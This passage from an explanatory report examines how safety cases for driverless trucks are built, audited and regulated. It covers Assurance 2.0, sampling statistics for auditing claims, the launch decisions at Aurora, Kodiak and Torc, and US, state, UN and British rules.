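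A reviewer can first check the argument alone by assuming that every sub-claim is true and looking for a way the main claim could still be false. In the earlier invented example, the truck detects an unlit vehicle from 250 metres and needs 226 metres to stop on a wet road. On a 4% downhill slope, gravity reduces its deceleration from 2.5 to about 2.1 metres per second squared, so it needs almost 258 metres. The truck hits the vehicle even though its detection and timing are as claimed. More tests of the sensors or the computer would not reveal this, because the mistake is in inferring the main claim from the sub-claims.

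The reviewer then checks whether each piece of evidence is relevant, valid and current. Suppose the detection claim has three reports behind it, each unusable for a different reason. The first shows 99% recall for parked vehicles in daylight, so it isn't relevant to night driving. The second describes 300 successful stops for a dark trailer that always stood beside the same cones. It isn't valid, because the truck may have braked for the cones. The third describes a sound set of night tests, but the developer has since replaced the camera used in them, so it is no longer current.

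A claim supported by good evidence may still have defeaters, which are reasons it might be false. For example, a wet, shiny trailer might reflect the lidar's light away from the truck. The reviewer should ask who looked for defeaters and what test result the team would have accepted as disproving the claim. If nobody can describe such a result, the tests were unlikely to reveal that the claim was false.

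Even when every supporting claim in a safety case looks nearly certain, a lot of doubt can remain about the top-level claim. If a claim needs five supporting claims to hold, and the reviewer is 95% confident in each, the reviewer should be only 77% confident in the claim, assuming the doubts are independent. With 100 necessary claims at 99% each, the figure is 37%. A real truck is less fragile than this because one part often makes up for another, as when a runtime monitor catches a planning mistake.

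### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method that makes these doubts part of the safety case. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe it as an extension of the Claims–Arguments–Evidence layout. Every step in the argument has to be one of five types, and authors can add a side claim to a step to explain why it is justified. For the unlit vehicle, the steps might look like this:

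| Type of step | Example | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion: make a vague claim specific | "Safe around stopped vehicles at night" becomes "stops before any stationary vehicle in its lane" | Stopping in the lane is the right response |
| Substitution: replace a claim with an equivalent one | "The installed software detects the vehicle" becomes "the tested software detects it" | The two builds make the same decisions |
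| Decomposition: split a claim | "Stops in time" becomes detection, timing and braking | Nothing else affects whether the truck stops in time |
| Calculation: derive a claim from numbers | 58 metres plus 168 metres is less than 250 metres | The truck can brake this hard on every road in its ODD |
| Evidence incorporation: connect a claim to a result | Timing logs support "within two seconds" | The computer was at its busiest during the tests |

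The downhill slope is a counterexample to the side claim about braking. In an ordinary safety case, the author might have assumed the braking figure without writing it down, and a reviewer would have had to notice that it was missing.

The case also lists doubts about its own argument, called defeaters. Its authors must answer each one or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. For the trailer beside the cones, a defeater might be "the truck brakes for the cones", and engineers could answer it by repeating the test without the trailer. Writing defeaters encourages authors to look for reasons why the truck might be unsafe, and it shows reviewers which doubts the authors considered. A short list may mean that few doubts exist or that nobody looked hard for them.

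The method aims for what its developers call indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement that the system is safe. That seems unattainable for a vehicle on public roads. Floods in San Antonio and Atlanta overturned part of Waymo's judgement even after its cars had driven well over a hundred million miles. Reviewers can make better use of the goal by asking what they might learn next month that would change their minds.

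Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the British developer Wayve, list several unsolved problems with Assurance 2.0, including how to measure confidence, how to manage remaining doubts, and how to handle defeaters in practice. They propose a template for finding missing claims. It divides a vehicle's development into three phases: requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. They split each phase into steps and examine every step under six headings from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment.

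Chen and colleagues go too far in saying the template helps authors identify a complete set of arguments. A heading such as "environment" will remind an author to consider the weather, but someone still has to think of specific hazards such as crosswinds.

### Reviewing hundreds of claims

Developers have put considerable effort into building safety cases, but systematic ways of evaluating them remain underdeveloped, according to *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, SAE International, April 2026). Wagner's three-stage method reviews the argument separately from the evidence, so that a long test report cannot make up for a missing step in the reasoning.

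Assessors check the argument by tracing the developer's claims to safety cases that other experts have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case. If the reference case has a branch on crosswinds and the developer's has none, the gap is easy to find. A hazard missing from both cases will stay hidden. Assessors use a structured process to judge the quality of the evidence. Wagner applied the method to several developers' cases while the developers were still building their vehicles, when fixing a gap is cheaper than just before launch.

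UL 4600 is the standard for the whole vehicle's safety argument. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, assessments against it concentrate on whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. That is a narrower question than whether the truck should launch. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the independent assessor may be an employee of the developer. According to Underwriters Laboratories, which published the standard, UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety, no acceptable level of risk and no requirements for ethical release decisions. The people who decide on the launch therefore have to set the acceptable level of risk themselves or take it from the law.

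### Aurora's launch decision

At Aurora, the Safety Review Board decides whether to launch. Its members lead functions such as software, hardware and operations, and they support the chief executive, Chris Urmson, who is ultimately accountable for safety. Before a launch, according to Aurora, the board reviews the safety case, test results, key measurements, risk assessments and the readiness of operating procedures. It then decides collectively whether to let the operation go ahead, impose conditions or restrictions, or postpone it, as Aurora explained in 2022. It also reviews the status of the company's safety cases every quarter, including their assumptions, limitations and open findings.

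Aurora treats completion of the safety case as a key threshold for driving without an operator. When a requirement passes, Aurora updates the evidence and closes the claim. When one fails, the company discusses the risk and then resolves it, mitigates it or has the board accept it, so the safety case can be complete even if the truck did not pass every test.

Suppose the invented truck's brakes must take hold within two seconds, but in some tests they take 2.3. Engineers could resolve the problem by speeding up the software until the truck passes. They could mitigate it by making the truck drive more slowly on wet nights. Or the board could accept it, because the truck would still stop 15 metres short of the unlit vehicle, rather than the planned 24.

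Accepting a failed requirement can be reasonable, since engineers usually build a margin into it. But several requirements may share the same margin. In the table below, the board could defend accepting any one of the shortfalls, but a truck with all three hits the vehicle:

| What falls short | Distance to spare |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 m |
| The brakes take hold after 2.3 seconds | 15 m |
| The truck detects one type of trailer from only 240 metres | 14 m |
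| Worn brakes slow the truck at 2.3 metres per second squared | 9 m |
| All three together | None: the truck hits the trailer at about 15 mph |

Aurora's board examines the outstanding risks in a Global Risk Review. The review is a good time to find combinations of these risks, provided somebody has worked out which ones reduce the same margin.

The board also has a conflict of interest. Its members run the departments that have worked towards the launch, and Aurora's release process considers business and legal risks as well as safety. If the board accepts a risk, the tow-truck crew on the shoulder bears most of it. Aurora's safety report describes a common risk matrix but gives no upper limit on the risk the board may accept.

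Aurora has some checks on the board. Employees can report safety concerns without punishment and can ask the company to ground the fleet. An outside advisory board meets Aurora every month, but it only advises and does not approve launches. In June 2024, Aurora hired TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, to audit its safety management system. The auditors spent two months reading documents and interviewing Urmson, safety leaders and randomly chosen employees. Aurora reports that they found the system effective and better than industry guidance requires. This is evidence that concerns reach the right people, but the auditors did not assess how the truck drives.

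For each accepted risk, a careful board would record the reason and the person responsible, limit its approval to a set number of trucks or a set period, and choose a safety performance indicator to determine when it would reopen the decision. For the slow brakes, it could do so after any measured delay above 2.3 seconds.

### What "93% complete" measures

Kodiak AI introduced its readiness figure, the Autonomy Readiness Measure, in late 2025 and calculates it separately for each kind of operation. The figure for industrial sites such as the Permian Basin oilfield is 100%. For highways, Kodiak reported 84% in February 2026, 86% in April, 91% in July, 93% at the end of August and 96% in September.

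The highway figure shows that Kodiak is working steadily through a list of what it intends to prove. The figure rose 12 points in about seven months. At that pace, Kodiak would finish the last four in early December, which fits its plan to launch by the end of the year. An investor can reasonably use the figure to follow the schedule.

The percentage of items closed is much less useful for judging safety, because it doesn't show how much each item matters. Suppose a safety case has 500 items and 35 are open, which makes it 93% complete by count. If those 35 items cover hazards that make up 40% of the estimated risk, the case is only 60% complete by risk.

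Kodiak says the remaining work is mostly final engineering verification and validation, which suggests that the open items are harder than average. Engineers can finish a requirements document or a training manual no matter how well the truck drives, but a validation test can show that the truck isn't good enough. They may then also have to reopen claims they had counted as complete.

The total number of claims can also change, because engineers should add claims to the case when they discover a hazard. If they added 20 to the invented case, completion would fall from 93% to 89%, even though the developer would know more about its truck. Each highway figure that Kodiak has published this year is higher than the last. Kodiak may have found few new hazards, or it may have finished old claims faster than it added new ones. If it published the number of open claims and the total each month, readers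 could tell which.

Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, says "we know exactly what stands between us" and driverless highway operations. This can be true only of the claims already listed in the safety case, because the list omits any hazard that nobody has thought of.

Kodiak also decides for itself when an item is "materially complete". Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports the share that the company "considers" complete. An outside assessor could test these judgments by drawing 50 of the completed items at random and checking whether the evidence supports them.

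### Edge Case's audit of Aurora

In the first quarter of 2026, Aurora hired Edge Case, a Pittsburgh company that assesses autonomous systems, to audit its safety case. Edge Case announced the result of the three-month audit in June. The auditors had broad access to Aurora's systems and staff. They reviewed the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims they chose themselves, and compared the case with NHTSA's safety elements, UL 4600, ISO 26262 and industry best practices.

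Edge Case found the safety case well structured, in line with industry best practice and actively maintained. This is meaningful evidence because a developer with a disorganised or outdated case would have struggled to answer three months of questions from specialists. The structural review is the more convincing part because it covered the whole case. An assessor who reads the full argument tree can notice that a branch such as crosswinds is missing, which a sample of the existing claims would not reveal.

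The announcement goes further than these findings when it describes the truck as ready for American highways and says that the audit confirmed Aurora's safety claims "are backed by hard facts". The auditors checked only some of the claims, and the announcement doesn't state how many they checked, how they chose them, or whether any fell short. It also doesn't identify the software release. Aurora had launched a year before this audit, so the launch did not depend on it. Edge Case's findings apply to the new trucks of July 2026 only as far as the safety case and its evidence stayed the same.

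Urmson sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Edge Case disclosed this in the announcement and said that he does not help select projects, or review or influence the content of reports. This safeguard prevents direct interference, but the auditors still knew that their client's chief executive helped govern their employer, so they might hesitate to report a damaging finding without anyone asking them to hold back. Aurora also paid for the work, although clients pay for most audits.

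The finding may still be right, but it deserves less weight than the same finding from a company with no ties to Aurora. Another assessor could repeat part of the work, or Edge Case could publish the full report so that others can check its reasoning.

Philip Koopman led the development of UL 4600 with Underwriters Laboratories while he was at Edge Case. Few assessors can know the standard better than Edge Case, but the company may overlook the same hazards as the people who wrote it.

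### What a sample of claims can show

Suppose a safety case has 1,000 claims, and an assessor draws 60 at random and finds them all sound. If 48 of the 1,000 were defective, the chance of the first claim drawn being sound would be 952 in 1,000. If it was sound, the chance for the second would be 951 in 999, and so on. Multiplying all 60 chances gives a 4.8% chance that a case with 48 defective claims would pass this check. At 95% confidence, the assessor can therefore say only that the case has no more than about 48 defective claims.

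The chance of missing a defect is much higher when few claims are defective:

| Defective claims among 1,000 | Chance that a random 60 include none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 48 | 5% |

A single defective claim, such as one about detecting unlit vehicles, can lead to a death. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10 claims are defective, the assessor would have to check 258 and find them all sound. To show with the same confidence that none are defective, the assessor would have to check 950 and find them all sound.

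The calculation also assumes that the assessor recognises every defective claim in the sample. If it notices only half of them, the limit rises from about 48 to about 95. If it recognises them all and finds one among the 60, the limit is about 75, and fixing that claim leaves any other defective claims in place. The developer should find out why its staff approved the claim and look for the same mistake elsewhere.

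Aurora's driverless case had almost 500 claims in 2022. In a case of 500, finding no defects in a random sample of 60 would still allow for about 23 defective claims. Calculating the figure for Edge Case's audit requires the sample size, and the formula would not apply if the auditors deliberately chose the claims that worried them most. Finding no defects in those claims may well be more reassuring than finding none in a random sample, but it would not limit how many of the remaining claims could be defective.

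An assessor can combine the two approaches. If 100 of the 1,000 claims concern failures that could kill someone directly, the assessor can check all 100 and a random sample of 60 from the other 900. Finding no defects would still allow for about 43 defective claims among the 900, but none among the 100 critical ones, as long as the assessor recognised every defect.

### Torc's launch condition

One of Torc's conditions for driving without anyone in the cab is that a third party endorses its safety case. The assessor evaluates the framework and the argument, and reviews the quality and adequacy of the evidence for each claim. If the assessor examines the evidence for every claim, this avoids the sampling problem, but the assessor can still misjudge a claim.

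The condition also gives the assessor more power than Edge Case had at Aurora. An unfavourable audit there could have embarrassed the company, but the trucks were already running and Aurora's board decides on launches. At Torc, the assessor can hold up the launch by withholding its endorsement. The assessor would have less power if Torc could replace it for being unwilling to endorse, or count a qualified endorsement as enough. Torc could strengthen the condition by naming the assessor in advance and publishing any change.

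Torc's assessor gives feedback during development, which, as in Wagner's method, helps engineers correct a weak argument early. But an assessor who has suggested how to fix a claim is no longer fully independent when judging it. A developer could have one team of assessors give advice and another make the final judgement.

Torc does not say who has to endorse the safety case. It names Edge Case and Stanford's Center for AI Safety among the third parties it works with. Torc is also the first publicly announced commercial partner for Guardian, an Edge Case product that uses AI to help engineers identify hazards. If Edge Case endorsed the safety case, it would be judging a customer's list of hazards that its own product had helped to produce. As with Urmson's board seat, a second assessor without that connection would address the conflict.

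Torc also has an internal safety board, under its chief safety officer, Steve Kenner. That board can consider matters an outsider may not know about, such as whether the roadside crews are ready. The internal and external reviews complement each other as long as neither group assumes the other has checked the hard parts.

### Confirmation bias and closed files

People who have to argue that a truck is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. They may run tests they expect it to pass, blame a bad result on a faulty instrument, and stop searching once they have enough evidence to support the claim. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias among the problems that Assurance 2.0 has not solved. They also note that engineers sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made.

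Torc produces the evidence for its safety case during ordinary design and testing, and writes the claims early enough to influence the design. This makes it harder to invent a justification at the end. But the engineers who want the truck to succeed still produce most of the evidence.

Kodiak replies that its risk estimates count a lack of evidence against the truck. It uses a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumed failure rate and updates it as results come in. Suppose engineers assume that the truck fails in 1 of 100 encounters of one type and give that assumption the weight of 100 tests. After 900 more tests without a failure, the estimate falls to 1 in 1,000. After only ten such tests, it is still 1 in 110, so the engineers have a reason to test more. The method counters bias only if the starting assumption is pessimistic. If the engineers began at 1 in 100,000, an untested situation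 would look safe, so an assessor should review the starting figures as closely as the test results.

A developer can also measure how well its reviewers find flaws by secretly planting some in a copy of the safety case. Suppose the reviewers find 12 of 20 planted flaws, or 60%, along with 30 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the safety case had about 50 real flaws, and about 20 remain. Real flaws are probably harder to find, because the reviewers share some of the assumptions that led to them, so 20 is likely too low.

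The other common criticism is that outsiders have to trust an argument they cannot read. Aurora says its case includes thousands of pieces of evidence, nearly all of which stay inside the company. It replies that its framework lets it share its approach and progress with customers, regulators and the public, and it has published the top four levels of claims. Few safety cases in other industries are public in even this much detail, but readers of those four levels can see only what Aurora intends to prove, not whether it has proved it. Torc says industry self-assessment isn't enough and offers outside review and openness with regulators.

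Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private, because detailed test results could help competitors and a description of how to defeat a sensor could help an attacker. Neither reason applies to the number of claims, the number an assessor checked and found defective, the failed requirements that the board accepted, or the software release that the audit covered. With that information for Edge Case's audit, and an explanation of how the auditors chose their sample, anyone could repeat the calculation above for Aurora's real safety case.

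## What regulators ask to see

A regulator with the legal authority could order Edge Case and Aurora to disclose information they have kept private, including how many claims the auditors checked. In the United States, no federal agency reviews a safety case before a driverless truck begins operating. Two bills in Congress would require developers to write one, but neither had become law by early December 2026.

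### Three American regulators

NHTSA regulates vehicles, FMCSA regulates the companies that run trucks between states, and the states regulate drivers and most other aspects of road use. NHTSA's guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0 Best Practices for State Legislatures*, strongly encourages states to leave regulation of the design and performance of automated driving systems to the federal government.

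American manufacturers must themselves certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. They don't need NHTSA's approval before they sell a truck, but NHTSA can test whether it complies. The air-brake standard, for instance, requires most loaded tractors to stop from 60 mph within 250 feet, and anyone with a test track can check whether a truck does.

Nothing comparable exists for driving software. The standards are "primarily designed around human-driven vehicles", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A tractor with an ordinary cab can meet all of them even if its software never detects an unlit trailer.

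NHTSA's main powers over the software apply after launch, when it collects crash reports, investigates defects and oversees recalls. It can investigate anything that made a vehicle dangerous, including timing and rare events, but usually only after something has gone wrong. In its July letter about first responders, described in Mondaq (2026), NHTSA said that driverless vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. It called this a "functional insufficiency", a term used in ISO 21448. NHTSA threatened enforcement and summoned developers to meetings, but the letter set no standard for testing their vehicles.

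FMCSA's rules cover areas such as inspections, maintenance, drivers' hours and warning devices. They don't cover the truck's software, although the carrier's work, such as mounting sensors, affects whether the software gets good data. In 2023, according to comments by AAMVA (2023), the association of state motor vehicle administrators, the agency asked whether carriers should have to show that they have suitable safety management controls before running Level 4 or 5 trucks between states. More than three years later, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) described the Department of Transportation as still working to update its regulations.

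### Texas and California

Texas used to let companies run driverless trucks without state authorisation. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, a company needs authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before it runs vehicles commercially with no one aboard. The company has to state that its trucks can obey traffic law, meet federal vehicle standards, carry a recording device and reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails. It also has to file the emergency services plan described earlier. The department can suspend or restrict the authorisation if the trucks endanger the public.

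Texas can hold a company responsible and stop it from operating, but the state gets little evidence about the truck. It accepts one statement about reaching a minimal risk condition in place of everything a safety case would have to prove about monitors, common-cause failures and stopping places.

California barred self-driving trucks of more than 10,000 pounds from public roads until 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles began allowing them. Companies need separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to operate commercially. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the department's proposal described the permit process as tailored to each manufacturer's technology and operating environment. Officials can therefore ask about latency or rare events, though some will probably ask more thoroughly than others.

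The proposal also limited trucks to routes that are legal for their size and weight. It barred them from local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, except on the shortest route between a freeway and places such as depots and fuel stations. Test drivers, remote drivers and remote assistants would need training.

The proposal also included a minimum of 500,000 test miles for heavy trucks at each stage. Officials can easily check a mileage total, but this one would provide little evidence about fatal crashes, just like Aurora's driverless total of the same size. The department would learn more from the same miles if it asked for a breakdown by software release and driving conditions.

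Teamsters California, a union body that represents drivers, sued the department over the new regulations in August 2026 (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

Other states have different requirements, and Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix crosses three of them. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9705. Commercial motor vehicles*, Arizona applies its ordinary commercial vehicle rules, except those that by their nature apply only to a human driver. An Ohio bill would let trucks run with no one on board if they meet federal vehicle standards, stay within their operating limits and have plans for system failures and dealing with the police. According to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?*, the bill probably won't advance before 2027.

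Texas already relies on the federal vehicle standards, and Ohio would do the same. Since those standards don't test driving software, a truck can meet both state and federal requirements without either government having examined how it drives.

### The BUILD America 250 Act

The BUILD America 250 Act is a five-year, $580 billion transport bill with a section on automated trucks and buses. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a national safety standard for them. A manufacturer would have to show, through a safety case, that its vehicle is at least as safe as one driven by a human. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026), the manufacturer would then certify its own vehicle.

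According to *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* (Cannon, 2026), the safety case would have to cover, among other things, the hardware and software, how the sensors work together, the ODD and the environments used for validation tests. The manufacturer would also need a cybersecurity plan. It would have to give the department its arguments and evidence, but under self-certification it would not have to wait for the department to agree with them.

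The bill gives updates more attention than current American rules do. The manufacturer would have to revise the safety case before making "any significant material changes" to the system, according to the bill's text in Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026). How much this requires depends largely on who decides which changes are significant. A new camera obviously counts, but a developer might well decide that a change like the new logging program in the earlier example does not.

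The bill would give the manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 truck the driving duties of a human driver, even if the truck failed to notice that it had left its ODD. If a truck drove onto a frozen bridge, for example, the manufacturer could not avoid responsibility on the grounds that the ODD excluded ice.

The minimum list of reportable crashes is narrower than a safety engineer would want. It covers crashes that involve a death, a serious injury, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle or a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. The TuSimple crash revealed a serious fault, but it would meet none of these conditions unless the truck was towed. The department could add to the list, and near misses of this kind would be a good first addition.

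The bill would also require the department to limit how many trucks one remote assistant may look after. It would allow warning beacons on the cab and, according to Reason (2026), prevent FMCSA from banning them later. Ruling out a ban seems unwise while there is so little evidence about the beacons.

Three detailed summaries, by Sidley, Cannon and the law firm Holland & Knight, don't mention any duty to run a safety management system, which is a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. TÜV SÜD audited Aurora's system. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress in July to make such systems mandatory. This requirement would be a useful addition, because a safety case can be sound at certification and out of date six weeks later if nobody is responsible for maintaining it.

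The title of Holland & Knight's summary, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), is misleading because only the House transportation committee had approved the bill, by 62 votes to 2 in May. According to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026), the full House never voted on it, and Congress will probably extend the existing transport law again before it expires on 11 December.

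The Congress that meets in January 2027, with Democrats controlling the House, will then decide. Some transport campaigners want Democrats to abandon the bill, but Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the committee, has said that talks are not "starting from scratch" (Streetsblog USA, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, 2026). The truck provisions may therefore survive, but they are not currently binding.

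The other bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, covers automated vehicles more generally and has not passed either. It would require manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

### NHTSA's planned performance standard

On 30 July 2026, NHTSA announced that it would develop the first national performance standard for automated vehicles with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the body that defined the automation levels. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the federal government will contribute $5 million over three years to gather data and create the standard. The announcement set no requirements, and nobody can yet say whether the standard will include a latency limit or a test with an unlit trailer.

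NHTSA also opened a public docket to update its 2017 guidance. The topics include safety management systems, remote assistance, and what a vehicle should do after a crash or near emergency crews. Developers can learn from the guidance what the agency expects, but they don't have to follow it.

Much of Aurora's planned growth in driverless trucks could happen before either federal standard applies. The partnership with SAE's affiliate runs until the middle of 2029. If Congress passed the BUILD America 250 Act in mid-2027, the department's two years would end at about the same time. Aurora plans to have about 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and 30,000 by 2030.

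### Approval before launch

Under the United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, a government authority would examine the evidence first. UN experts endorsed the text in January 2026, and it could take effect in early 2027. The regulation covers heavy goods vehicles as well as cars.

In countries that apply the regulation, a manufacturer will need approval before selling the system. The approval authority, or a technical body it appoints, audits the manufacturer's safety management system and assesses the safety case. It then checks the claims with tests on a track and on public roads. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems to the authority.

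A developer must pass the tests as well as present a safety case, so a good argument alone is not enough. An authority that checks only a sample of the claims can miss a defective one, as a private auditor can. The United States doesn't belong to the agreement under which countries issue these approvals, so trucks in Texas won't need such an approval.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires authorisation before a vehicle may drive itself. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for whether the vehicle can drive safely and legally, and a licensed operator is responsible for running journeys with nobody in charge on board. One company may do both jobs. The government plans to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027.

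The division of responsibility will matter when an incident has more than one cause. A commentary on Mondaq gives the example of a delivery van with mud over a sensor. The company behind the software might argue that the van should never have left the depot, while the operator might argue that the software should have detected the mud. Investigators would want to know who inspected the sensor, what fault messages the operator received and whether anyone had installed the latest safety updates. Both companies therefore need records of what they did.

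British haulage firms already need a goods vehicle operator's licence, so the same truck journey could come under two licensing systems, each with its own meaning of "operator".

The Act makes it an offence for these companies to withhold or falsify information relevant to safety. A dishonest safety case could therefore lead to prosecution as well as the loss of permission to drive. The government has not yet finalised the safety principles it will use to judge vehicles. The consultation draft discussed earlier focuses on how a vehicle behaves, so the test could include an unusual scene, but a vehicle that behaves well for the wrong reason might pass.

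The next table compares how far the rules cover four problems that detection scores do not address. FMCSA's current rules cover none of them, and NHTSA's planned standard has no content yet.

| Rules | Timing | Rare events | Explanation | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, current powers | After a failure | After a failure | Crash reports, with no duty to explain decisions | Recalls of faulty software |
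| Texas | No | No, apart from the company's statement that the truck can stop safely | A recorder that may store only speed and direction | No |
| California | If officials ask | If officials ask | Sensor data from 30 seconds before a collision | New approval for a wider ODD |
| BUILD America 250 Act (not law) | Only as part of the general safety case | Through validation tests and a list of driving skills still to be defined | Possible rules on records | A revised safety case before significant changes |
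| UN regulation | Through the safety case and tests | Through the safety case and tests | Stored driving data | Separate UN rules for software updates |
| British Act | Through tests of behaviour | Through tests of behaviour | Duties to give investigators information | Continuing duties on the authorised company |

None of these rules requires a developer to prove that its explanations reflect how the system made its decisions. Investigators in California or Britain could obtain a recording of a crash and still have to accept the company's account of why the truck braked.

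### Fixed tests or safety cases

American vehicle regulation has worked mainly through fixed tests. Every vehicle faces the same test, outsiders can repeat it, and two trucks' results can be compared directly. A test of emergency response could be just as concrete. For example, a bill introduced by Representative Kevin Mullin would require companies to answer a hotline for first responders within 30 seconds and have their vehicles comply within two minutes with an order to avoid an area.

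These limits are clear but incomplete. A truck at 65 mph covers more than two miles in two minutes and may not reach an exit in that distance. A company could also answer every call within 30 seconds and still leave a locked truck blocking the only open lane for an hour.

The greater weakness of a fixed test is that developers can train for it. Suppose a regulator publishes 20 cut-ins that every truck must handle without a collision, and one truck hits the other car in 5% of such cut-ins. Its engineers can adjust the software until the truck passes all 20 while barely changing its overall collision rate. If the regulator instead drew 20 cut-ins at random on the day of the test, the truck would have a 36% chance of passing. With 59 cut-ins, the chance would fall to 5%. The test would be just as objective, because the regulator could publish the range and the pass mark in advance and keep only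 the draw secret.

Like road miles, randomly drawn tests are not enough to measure rare failures, so a regulator would need other methods as well. To show with 95% confidence that a truck fails fewer than 1 in 10,000 cut-ins, a regulator would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. At 20 staged tests a day, that would take more than four years for one kind of event and one version of the software.

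A safety case can include those methods and can change when the truck does. Sidley notes this flexibility but asks how regulators would judge whether a manufacturer had shown enough. The bill's standard makes that judgment harder because "a human-driven commercial motor vehicle" could mean several things. A truck with 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles would be safer than the average American truck, at about 1.8, but more dangerous than the hypothetical 0.9 used earlier for highway routes. Two honest developers could choose different benchmarks and reach opposite conclusions about whether that truck meets the standard.

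Developers support the bill. Torc's chief executive, Peter Vaughan Schmidt, told Cannon that a federal standard could help ensure the rigour and accountability that the public expects. Don Burnette of Kodiak said the bill would replace "today's patchwork of state regulations" with a single standard. That overstates its effect, because states would keep considerable freedom to restrict driverless trucks. According to Sidley, the federal government could override a stricter state rule only through a separate proceeding, for instance by finding that the rule has no safety benefit, and has seldom used this power.

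Drivers' groups object mainly to self-certification. OOIDA, the small truckers' association, called it "very troubling" in a statement to Trucking Dive (2026). Manufacturers already certify their own electronic logging devices, which record drivers' hours. In Land Line's *Cybersecurity concerns fuel OOIDA’s support for Connected Vehicle bill* (2026), OOIDA complains that the government required no outside testing of these devices first, and that many reports of vulnerability to hackers followed.

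Jonathan Wood, a truck driver who spent 21 years in aircraft maintenance, makes a similar comparison with the Boeing 737 MAX. The American aviation regulator had delegated much of that aircraft's certification to Boeing's employees, though Wood overstates this by suggesting that Boeing certified it alone. He wants independent tests in conditions such as construction zones, mountain grades and burst tyres. He also wants companies to report remote interventions and stops in a minimal risk condition, which would provide far more information than a list of serious crashes.

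These are good arguments for outside checks, but they don't favour fixed tests over safety cases. The logging devices had no safety case. Manufacturers certified them against a government specification, and the lack of outside checks still caused trouble. An independent assessor can examine a safety case, as the UN regulation requires, and manufacturers can certify their own fixed-test results, as they do for brakes.

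Confirmation bias and underdeveloped review methods, discussed earlier, support the drivers' concern about who does the checking. A regulator that accepts a safety case but lacks the staff to challenge it may learn less than it would from a simple braking test.

A regulator could get most of the benefits of both by letting each developer make its own safety argument but standardising how it reports a few measurements. For example, every developer might have to report the distance at which its truck detects an unlit trailer on a wet night, the slowest braking response when the computer is under its heaviest load, and the share of injected faults that end with the truck parked out of traffic. The regulator could repeat some of these measurements on a truck of its choice, under randomly chosen conditions. Whole safety cases would still be hard to compare, but an official could see that one truck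 detects the trailer 80 metres later than another and ask the first truck's developer why it considers that safe.
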